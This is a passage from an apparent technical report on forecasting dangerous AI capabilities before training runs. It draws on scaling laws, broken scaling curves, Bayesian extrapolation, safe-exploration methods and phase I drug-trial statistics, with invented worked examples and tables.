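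Together with the hints and proxy metrics of the previous section, these methods can reveal a trend across models that seemed to show none. But repeated attempts help only if some succeed, and on long tasks none may. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a model manages each step half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. An evaluator would have to test the steps separately and then guess how well the model could combine them.

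A benchmark score near zero reveals little about scores a few months later. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the puzzles came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A straight line through the early spring scores would have predicted a score near zero for the autumn.

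This does not prove that the ability appeared suddenly as compute grew, because the three models come from two companies and differ in much more than training compute. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. The same trained model had two scores 37 points apart, so a forecast based on training compute alone could not have predicted both.

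### Breaks

Even a clear slope among small models can change later. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that do this. With a single break, it is

y = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is a loss or an error rate and C is the training compute. The number a is the value that y approaches with unlimited compute, and b sets the height of the curve. The break lies at compute d. If a is zero, the curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales on either side of the break, with slope −c₀ before it and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. A small f makes the change of slope sharp and a large f makes it gradual. Each further break multiplies in another bracket of the same form.

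The formula also shows why early points cannot locate a break. When C is far below d, (C/d)^(1/f) is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1. Then d, f and c₁ have almost no effect on y, so no analysis of those points can recover them. In the following invented example, a is 0, c₀ is 0.05, c₁ is 0.3, and f is 0.2 for the sharp break and 1 for the gradual one.

| Compute, relative to the break | Error rate with no break | With a sharp break | With a gradual break |
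|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.1 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 47.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |

A developer whose largest run had used a tenth of the compute at the break could not tell a sharp break from no break. A gradual break gives some warning, because the error rate is already two percentage points lower at that scale. But the developer would see only one column of the table, and would probably fit a slightly steeper straight line to it. Extending that line to ten times the compute at the break predicts an error rate of about 49%, but the true rate is 26%.

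Caballero and colleagues nevertheless report good extrapolations. On an existing benchmark, their formula was the most accurate of five for 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runner-up. In most of their tests, though, the data surrounded a break, so the curve could already have started to bend within the points used for fitting. A more flexible formula does not solve the problem of predicting a break that lies entirely beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues also point out that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, so a close fit to past runs is weak evidence about future ones.

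### How many tasks scale smoothly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that on 18 of them (39%), the score followed a simple trend as the loss fell. On the other 28, the score got worse as the models improved, went up and down, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or jumped.

Small changes in a study could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The first group had used fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses were too similar, while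 the other tested a wider range of models and found one.

The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. When the researchers measured it on ordinary web text, models trained on either of two collections of text followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but when they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On another test, CoQA, switching from web text to code reversed which collection seemed to improve scores faster.

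These findings seem to contradict Krajewski and colleagues, who forecast twelve benchmarks to within about two points. The two studies selected their data differently. Krajewski's team chose popular benchmarks, held the mix of training data fixed, and excluded runs that scored close to chance from the simple fit. They state that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task, and that fits below it can be brittle. Lourie's team counted every task in the earlier study, including those on which the scores jumped.

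A developer can have some confidence in a forecast once a score has risen clearly above guessing and several runs have followed the curve. For a task that nobody has checked yet, the 39% figure is the better guide. That figure comes from one study's models and tasks, so it may not hold for others, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may improve forecasts. But a developer watching for a dangerous ability can't choose only the tasks that scale predictably, and wants the warning before the score rises above guessing.

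### Small models and long extrapolations

Part of the trouble with small models comes from how people train them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied **hyperparameters**, the settings developers choose before a run, such as how far each update moves the model's parameters. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and used it to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model.

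With only 4 or 16 settings tried at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 of the best loss (measured in bits per character), compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a setting that good 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A team that tunes lightly will tend to overstate the losses of its smallest models most, which can make the curve look steeper than it is.

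Careful tuning is practical with small models. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Long extrapolations were still unreliable after tuning. When the researchers drew several separate samples of 128 runs and fitted a law to each, the laws agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, and their estimates of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute varied widely. The worked example in the previous section had the same weakness.

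As a practical example, the paper compares two ways of arranging a language model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a workable range. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. If each arrangement was assumed to have its own limiting loss, the one called post-norm appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond any tested. If both were assumed to have the same limiting loss, the one called pre-norm stayed ahead. The two assumptions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the experiment could not decide between them. The researchers favoured pre-norm, partly because it did better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune.

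*Small-Scale Experiments* presents small experiments as more promising for improving models than for forecasting what they can do. It relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same loss. A researcher can therefore use the loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. Estimating γ, however, requires knowing what a model will be able to do, and the paper concludes that small experiments can predict large-scale results only to a limited extent once the training data change.

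### The same training, different abilities

The link between loss and ability can also fail when the data stay the same. Each training run starts with random parameter values and goes through the training text in a random order, both determined by a number called the **random seed**. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so they don't see how the results would differ with another seed.

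Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. When the researchers followed individual seeds from one size to the next, the scores of many seeds also jumped, while others rose smoothly. In a similar counting task, the researchers could produce either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line just by choosing the seed.

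This complicates both sides of the dispute over emergence. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring alone does not explain the jumps. But the ability first became possible at a smaller size than the one at which a jump appeared. The first highly successful runs came from models with three layers, before success was the usual result.

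Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model's chance of acquiring an ability is 10% at one size, 30% at the next and 60% at the one after that. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is about a 25% chance (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4) that none of the three acquires the ability. The curve used for the forecast would then be flat at zero, even though most models trained at the largest size would have the ability.

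The researchers found similar clusters in a real language model with half a billion parameters. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they randomised the last layers of an existing one in 80 different ways and continued its training. Questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU made up 10% of the new training data. Some of the 80 models then scored near zero on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Almost all the models failed to use the format when trained with 5% MMLU data, and all of them used it with more than 20%. A model three times as large used it consistently with 10%.

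The losses of the 80 models on their training text showed no such clusters, so a developer who looked only at the loss could not have told which models had learned to answer the questions. This is evidence against the claim that equal loss means equal ability, though it may still hold for abilities that every run acquires.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. The addition models were tiny, and the language models had lost their last layers and had to relearn a format, which is much simpler than learning a new skill. In both experiments the larger models succeeded more consistently, which suggests that chance matters most near the size at which an ability first appears. A developer would also most want a forecast of γ near that size.

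### Limits that move after pre-training

A forecast of what a training run will produce can also go out of date, because the methods developers use to improve a model after pre-training keep getting better. These methods include reinforcement learning and training on examples of good answers. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that such later training can change the scores their formula predicts.

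Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the relation between compute and benchmark scores has changed over time in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected results for about 5,000 openly available models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of models should be at or below for a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than to the average score. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period, and checked it against the next.

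| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ operations | Did the limit move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 70% | little |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | little |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56% | little |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | little |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 54% | clearly upwards |

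For the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That error matters for safety because only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the limit, so a difference of two points can mean that twice as many do. The later periods were also only about three months long, and the researchers tested the curves only at amounts of compute that both the earlier and later periods covered. When they checked the limits against the additional models, released up to March 2026, the limits still held for most tasks, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

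The stable tasks depend heavily on knowledge, which models acquire mostly in pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, models already scored close to the limit after pre-training alone. They scored far below it in mathematics and instruction following, so later training had more room to help. In mathematics, the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of compute.

A separate analysis by Zhang and colleagues shows a much larger change for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated limit rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where it hardly moved in the other analysis. The rises may be larger because this analysis covers a longer period and holds the number of parameters fixed, not the compute. Developers have probably been training models of that size on more and more text.

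In the comparison with drug doses, γ can therefore fall while a developer is still estimating it. A model that was below a capability threshold when pre-training ended may cross it after better later training, with no change in its pre-training compute. If a dangerous ability depends mostly on reasoning, as the ability to carry out parts of a cyberattack might, its γ would probably drift as the mathematics limit did. An ability that depends mostly on stored knowledge might have a steadier γ.

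### A forecast for January 2026

Few forecasts of AI capabilities are precise enough to check later. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) is an exception. It predicted how well AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, would do at the start of 2026.

One forecasting method predicts benchmark scores from a model's release date instead of its training compute, because developers no longer publish compute for most of the best models. It fits a straight line from release date to Elo rating, a score based on how often people prefer a model's answers to another model's, and then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. In a test on 38 older models, its typical error for the leading ones was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting the scores directly from compute gave an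 error of 11.9 points, and going from compute through the Elo rating gave 19.7. Release date may work better because it also reflects improvements in training methods, which compute leaves out.

For each benchmark except the last, they made one forecast for agents with a simple set-up and another for agents with the best available tools and instructions:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
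|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The gap between agent set-ups was already large in 2025. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers' simple agent solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems, while the best public agent solved 62% with the same model.

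The 87% forecast was about six points too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025 and which was one of the strongest models available at the start of 2026. The error is well within the uncertainty Pimpale and colleagues stated, since their 95% interval for when the best agents would reach 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. They had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. The 54% forecast is harder to judge, because it applied to their own agent, which could exchange at most 50 messages per problem.

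The benchmark then turned out to be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. The forecasters' curve had assumed that a perfect score was possible. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 87% on this benchmark, a model with that capability could still have scored below it.

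## Bayesian updating of scaling curves and the choice of the next run

Most of the forecasts in the last two sections came from a single fitted curve, which can't give the probability of overshooting that a rule like EWOC requires. A forecaster can get that probability by keeping all the curves that fit the small runs reasonably well and weighting them with Bayes' rule.

In the earlier example of three small training runs, the fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.16 for a run a thousand times larger if the third loss was 2.78, and 2.22 if it was 2.79. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the third run's measured loss was 2.785 and that repeating a run typically changes its loss by about 0.01. If those two curves are the only candidates and start out equally likely, the posterior gives each a probability of 50%.

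Suppose evaluators expect a dangerous ability to appear once the loss falls below 2.18. A single curve drawn through 2.785 predicts a loss of 2.19, so the developer would expect the loss to stay just above the threshold, but the posterior gives a 50% chance of crossing it. A fourth run, at 10²² operations, would help to distinguish the two curves, which predict losses of 2.524 and 2.550 there. A result of 2.53 would raise the probability of the curve that leads to 2.16, and therefore of crossing the threshold, to about 85%.

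### Are the probabilities right?

A forecasting method is **calibrated** if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 90% of its 90% intervals should contain the true value. Researchers can check this on finished scaling curves by hiding the largest runs, forecasting their results from the smaller ones, and counting how many true values fall inside the intervals. Very wide intervals are no use to a developer even if they are calibrated, so a good test also gives narrower intervals a better score.

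Checking whether a method's intervals are calibrated takes many forecasts. If its 90% intervals contain the truth only 75% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least 17 out of 20 will contain it, and that result would look acceptable. Few developers have close to 20 comparable large runs.

The direction of the misses also matters. A calibrated 90% interval should miss about 5% of the time on each side. If the model turned out more capable than forecast in every miss, the intervals would still contain the truth 90% of the time, but the chance of this dangerous kind of miss would be 10% instead of 5%. A developer who wanted to use EWOC's 25% limit would therefore have to check whether the true threshold compute γ fell below the forecast's 25% quantile in about a quarter of past cases.

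### A network trained on artificial curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describe what they believe is the first Bayesian method for extrapolating scaling laws. They wanted a prior that includes curves with breaks. Standard Bayesian software has difficulty with such curves, so they trained a neural network to make the forecasts, repeating three steps:

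1. Draw an artificial scaling curve at random from the prior.
2. Cut the curve at some point and give the network only the part before the cut.
3. Adjust the network to raise the probability it assigns to the points after the cut.

The network trained on 1.6 million artificial curves. It does best in training if it learns how often curves with a given start continue in each possible way. Those frequencies are the posterior forecast under the prior, even though the network never explicitly applies Bayes' rule. Given the results of real training runs, the trained network produces a probability distribution for a larger run's result almost immediately.

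The prior contains three families of curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and then fall again. Researchers have seen this last pattern, called **double descent**, in real models. Each falling piece follows one of two published formulas. One is *y* = *a*(1/*x* + *d*)ᵇ, where *x* is the quantity being scaled and *a*, *b* and *d* are random numbers. The other can stay almost flat before it starts to fall. It is useful for forecasting abilities that small models lack, because a flat stretch may mean either that a model has stopped improving or that it has not yet started.

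Lee and colleagues tested the network on about 320 real curves, most of which show how performance changes with the amount of training data rather than compute. They measured accuracy by the typical error as a share of the true value. To judge the forecasts' uncertainty, they used the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the true value. Narrow forecasts score higher than wide ones when they are right and much lower when they are wrong.

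| Curves | Number | Error, network | Error, best rival | Log-likelihood, network | Log-likelihood, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| Larger collection of language models | 192 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Double descent | 16 | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.57 | 1.32 |

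The network was the most accurate on all four sets. Its advantage in log-likelihood was largest on double descent, where it gave the true values about 3.5 times as much probability density as the best rival. On the largest set, an older network that forecasts a single model's progress during training had a very slightly better log-likelihood, although the paper's text reports that the new network was better on both measures. The new network also did worse than simpler methods on machine translation, probably because those curves were so simple that a prior full of breaks and rises hurt its forecasts.

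The evidence on calibration is weaker. The paper reports the average squared gap between the stated confidence levels and the observed frequencies. The network had the smallest gap on three of the four sets, but its scores, from 0.05 to 0.11, correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. That would be very poor if the researchers calculated the frequencies over all the curves together. If they calculated a score for each curve and then averaged the scores, as they did for the other measures, the result is hard to interpret. A forecast that is too high at one point on a curve is usually too high at the next, so even a perfectly calibrated method could score as badly as 0.17. Either way, the results show that the network is better calibrated than most of its rivals, but not that its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time.

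### The assumption of no new break

How Lee and colleagues cut the artificial training curves matters more for safety than any of these scores. They cut curves that fall with breaks only after the last break, and curves that fall, rise and fall again only after the rise has begun. So whenever the visible part of a curve ended in a falling segment, no further break followed. From 1.6 million such training curves, the network learned to expect a falling curve to continue on the same trend.

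They did this deliberately, arguing that future breaks are too hard to predict, "because almost anything could happen", and that including them would make the forecasts excessively uncertain and less accurate. They also show a case where leaving out future breaks went wrong, a double-descent curve that was still falling at the cutoff and then rose.

This choice makes sense for a method scored on its average performance over ordinary curves, but it means the intervals hold only if no new break occurs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a break before the next run, and a break would put the result outside the interval. A 90% interval that is perfectly calibrated for the case of no new break then contains the truth only 72% of the time. In the earlier example of a sharp break, a network trained this way would probably have given a narrow interval around the unbroken curve's error rate of 53.5%,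 when the true rate was 26.8%.

Anyone could retrain the network with cuts in every segment, since the method needs only artificial curves. The intervals would widen, but their width would depend almost entirely on how often the chosen prior produces breaks.

### Choosing the most informative run

A posterior also helps a developer choose the next small run. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues gave a version of their network four points from a curve, then repeatedly added the point where its forecast was least certain. Its forecasts of the unseen points improved steadily and were generally much better than those of the other methods. But this selection rule ignored cost, and a forecast is often least certain far beyond the existing data, where runs cost the most.

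Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, include the cost. Their method, SL², starts with a list of runs that a developer could do, the cost of each, and a target region of much larger runs whose results the developer wants to predict. It first does some of the cheapest runs, then repeats four steps until the budget is gone:

1. Fit the scaling formula many times from different starting values, and keep every distinct fit that explains the data well.
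2. Calculate how uncertain the forecasts for the target region are, counting both the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits.
3. For each possible run, estimate how much its result would reduce that uncertainty, and divide by its cost raised to the power 0.4.
4. Do the run with the highest score.

Because the cost is raised to the power of 0.4, a run that costs ten times as much has to reduce the uncertainty only about 2.5 times as much to get the same score.

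Several distinct fits often remain plausible. In one example, fitting a formula from 2,048 starting points to the 12% of runs that used the least compute produced many separate solutions. The solutions that best fitted these runs did not reliably give the best predictions for the high-compute runs.

They tested SL² on 65 scaling formulas in eight groups, covering choices such as vocabulary size, the mix of training data and the learning rate. For six groups the budgets were 1, 5 and 10% of the cost of doing every available run, and for the other two they were 20, 35 and 50%. The score is *R*², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than guessing the average result. These are averages over the eight groups:

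| How the runs were chosen | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| To reduce uncertainty in the target region, using only the best fit | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL², using several fits | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Using all the runs gave an average of 0.71, so SL² did better with a fraction of the data. Most of its advantage over random choice came from aiming at the target region. Keeping several fits added only 0.04 at the smallest budget and almost nothing at the others. SL²'s scores also varied widely around these averages. With 10% of the budget, it scored 0.98 on vocabulary size but only 0.22 on learning rate and batch size, hardly better than guessing the average.

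More data can make a forecast worse if the formula is slightly wrong, because the fit then adjusts to small runs that behave differently from large ones. In the same tests, a fit to the cheaper half of the runs scored 0.32 on average, compared with 0.61 for a fit to the more expensive half.

If the formula is exactly right, small runs look much better. In the example with two curves, ten repeats of the run at 10²¹ operations use as much compute as one run at 10²². The curves' predictions differ by only 0.01 at the smaller size, but averaging ten results cuts the random error to about 0.003, so the difference is 3.2 times the error, compared with 2.6 times for the single larger run. The ten small runs would separate the two curves slightly better, but they would not show whether both were wrong at 10²².

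Li and colleagues acknowledge that SL² may be unreliable if there is an abrupt change that the small runs don't show and the formula doesn't allow for. Lee's network has the same weakness.

Both methods choose runs in order to learn, and neither limits harm. SL² penalizes an expensive run only for using up the budget. The run that would reduce uncertainty most would score just as high if it were also likely to cross a capability threshold. In a drug trial, choosing doses only to learn can put patients at high risk. For a two-parameter logistic curve, a classical design that estimates the parameters as precisely as possible (D-optimality, one of the rivals in the SL² tests) gives half the patients a dose with an 18% risk of a DLT and half a dose with an 82% risk, which no ethics committee would approve.

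### Exploring only where it is safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method designed to find the setting with the best result without testing any whose true result is below a fixed level *h*. The paper's medical example is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful and set back recovery.

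SafeOpt starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. It then assumes a limit on how fast the result can change, called a **Lipschitz constant**, *L*. Two settings a distance *d* apart can differ in their results by at most *L* × *d*. If the result at a tested setting is at least ℓ with high probability, SafeOpt treats another setting as safe when

ℓ − *L* × *d* ≥ *h*.

It chooses each test from settings that might be the best and settings near the edge of the safe region that might allow the region to grow, always picking the one whose result is most uncertain.

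The same calculation can be done for a training run, here with invented numbers. A developer wants a model's score on a dangerous task to stay below 50. The largest model so far scored 20, and the developer is confident that its true score is no higher than 24. If the score can rise by at most 40 points per order of magnitude of compute, the next run can use up to 4.5 times as much compute (0.65 orders of magnitude). This limit depends as much on the assumed maximum rate as on the data, and would fall to 2.1 times if the score could rise by 80 points per order of magnitude.

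If SafeOpt's assumptions hold, the chance that it ever tests an unsafe setting is at most δ, a number chosen in advance. This limit covers the whole search, whereas EWOC's α covers one step. SafeOpt may miss the best setting, because it never tests settings that lie beyond an unsafe region or too far from any setting it can show to be safe. In experiments with data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt rarely chose an unsafe setting, but a standard method without a safety limit soon did.

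The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Besides *L*, SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the function's **norm**, a number that is larger for functions that vary more. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine. It also reports that most programmers replace the margin of error required by the theory with a simple constant, often two standard deviations, which removes the guarantee. In the paper's simulations, a wrong bound on the norm caused significant safety violations, and the simple constants gave intervals that did not contain the true function.

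The safety of their own version depends only on *L* and a limit on the measurement error. An engineer can sometimes work out *L* from physics or detailed simulations. But as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out, estimating *L* is about as hard as estimating the norm.

Choosing *L* is harder still for AI capabilities, because developers have no equivalent of the engineer's physics. They would have to estimate *L* from earlier runs, and a break makes that estimate wrong. In the example with the sharp break, the error rate fell by about 10 points over the order of magnitude before the break and by 31 points over the next one. Even a developer who had set *L* at twice the fastest improvement so far would have set it too low.

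### What trials borrow from animal studies

Phase I investigators also have indirect evidence, from the toxicity studies in animals that regulators require before a drug's first trial in people. These studies give some idea of the safe dose, but it is hard to decide how far to trust them.

Animal doses have to be converted to human doses before the animals' results can be used. Zheng, Hampson and Jaki (2021), in *Bridging across patient subgroups in phase I oncology trials*, give a hypothetical example based on a real antibody. Under their prior, 10 mg per kilogram in a monkey is equivalent to about 3.2 mg per kilogram in a person, but the equivalent dose could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 5.5 mg per kilogram. They then use the animals' results as if they came from the equivalent human doses, while accounting for the uncertainty in the conversion.

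Even after conversion, the animals may be misleading. Statisticians allow for this with a **robust mixture prior**, which *Incorporating historical information to improve phase I clinical trial designs* (2020) writes as

*w* × informative prior + (1 − *w*) × vague prior.

The informative prior comes from the earlier data, the vague one spreads its probability widely, and *w* is the probability that the earlier data are relevant. Bayes' rule updates *w* along with everything else. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the probabilities that the two priors gave to the new results, the new weight is

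*w*′ = *w* × *m*₁ ÷ (*w* × *m*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *m*₂).

In an invented example, animal studies suggest a 10% risk of a DLT at some dose, and the investigators give this as much weight as two DLTs in 20 patients. The vague prior treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and *w* starts at 0.8. Three patients then receive the dose.

| DLTs in three patients | Probability under the animal prior | Probability under the vague prior | New *w* | Estimated risk | Estimate from the animal prior alone |
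|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 25% | 0.92 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 22% | 25% | 0.78 | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 25% | 0.36 | 45% | 17% |

When the patients' results agree with the animal data, the mixture gives almost the same estimate as the animal prior alone. When two of the three patients have DLTs, the mixture gives the animal data little weight. With a target DLT rate of 33%, investigators who used the animal prior alone would still consider the dose safe, but the mixture's estimate of the DLT rate is well above the target.

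Zheng and colleagues split the weight further, among each animal species, other groups of patients, and a prior that uses no data from either. Zheng and Hampson, in *A Bayesian decision‐theoretic approach to incorporate preclinical information*, adjust the weights after each cohort according to how well the animal data predicted the patients' results.

One problem with mixtures is that the starting value of *w* depends on the investigators' confidence in the old data, which is hard to express as a number. In the 2020 paper's simulations, a mixture also did worse than another prior. That prior often used the earlier data only up to the MTD estimated from them and was vague above it. It helped when the estimate was too low. In that case, a trial can run out of patients before it gathers enough evidence at higher doses.

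Small training runs resemble the animals here. They are cheap, relatively safe and done before the run that matters, but they may not predict it. A developer could take the informative part from a method like Lee's, which assumes no new break, and use the vague part to allow for one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fitted curves give a 2% chance that the next run will cross a capability threshold, and the vague part gives 40%. If *w* is 0.8, the overall chance is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%. If *w* is 0.4, it is about 25%. Halving the 2% to 1% would lower either figure by less than one percentage point, so improving the fit of the curve would help much less than finding out how often such curves can be trusted.

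Lourie, Hu and Cho found a simple trend on 18 of 46 tasks, which suggests a *w* of about 0.4 for a task that nobody has checked. More small runs will do little to improve this estimate. If both parts of the prior predict the same results for small models, those results don't change *w*, just as testing a drug on more monkeys cannot show whether people respond to it as monkeys do. The weight starts to change only when the developer trains a model large enough that the two parts predict different results.

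## What one training run shows, compared with a cohort of patients

More small runs cannot settle whether a curve continues, so the developer eventually has to train a larger model and test it. This yields very different data from a cohort in a drug trial. Three patients on the same dose are three separate draws from one dose-toxicity curve, and each gives one result, DLT or no DLT. A training run produces one model, which evaluators can test thousands of times. They can learn a lot about that model, but much less about what the same training compute would usually produce.

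### When nothing goes wrong

Most early steps in either field should pass without incident, so it matters how much an uneventful result rules out. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent observations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve for the risk at which that chance has fallen to 5%, which gives a 95% upper limit:

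upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Observations, all without an event | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For more than 30 observations, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/*n*.

If none of three patients has a DLT, the risk could still be almost twice a 33% target. Using data from one dose alone, investigators would need eight patients without a DLT before the upper confidence limit fell below the target. Carter and Woolson use the formula to plan a small trial of a drug to protect patients from hearing loss caused by the cancer drug cisplatin. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also took the protective drug and none lost hearing, the investigators could be 90% confident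 that the rate with that drug was below 31%.

The much lower limit after 10,000 queries is valid only if the observations are independent. Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions 100 times each, and it always responds to a given question the same way. The 10,000 queries then provide only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3.0%.

### Uncertainty within a model and between models

The 0.03% applies only to one model and one kind of query, even if the 10,000 queries are independent. One run that did not produce a dangerous ability is a single observation of how often runs of that size would produce it, so the upper limit on that rate is 95%. Because runs of the same size can differ in what they learn, lowering this limit requires repeating the run with other random seeds rather than asking the same model more questions. Three runs without the ability would still leave a limit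 of 63%.

The same distinction applies to test scores. Suppose a developer trains *R* models of the same size and asks each of them *n* questions. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of what such runs typically achieve, is

*b*²/*R* + *w*²/(*R* × *n*),

where *b* is the standard deviation between runs and *w* is the standard deviation between answers within a run. In this invented example, *b* is 5 percentage points and *w* is 50, which is right for yes-or-no questions that a model gets right half the time.

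| Runs | Questions per run | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 3.5 points |

Four runs with 100 questions each give a better estimate than one run with 10,000, because adding questions cannot bring the error for a single run below five points.

A developer deciding whether to release the model it has just trained can ignore variation between runs, because the decision concerns only that model. To choose the size of the next run, however, the developer needs to know what runs of the current size typically produce and how results change with size. In a drug trial, the dose-toxicity curve relates the risk of toxicity at one dose to the risk at the next, and results from new patients keep testing the curve.

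Evaluators sometimes state the equivalent assumption. METR measures a model's **time horizon**, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. It extended this conclusion to further development only "if trends hold", and testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not have shown whether they would.

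### Forecasting rare behaviour

A limit of 0.03% is also less reassuring once a model has many users, because a million queries at that rate would produce 300 harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to forecast harm that would appear only among many more queries. It measures each query's **elicitation probability**, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always pass a single test, but measuring that probability still helps to forecast how bad the worst queries might be.

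If *Q*(*n*) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among *n* queries, their formula amounts to

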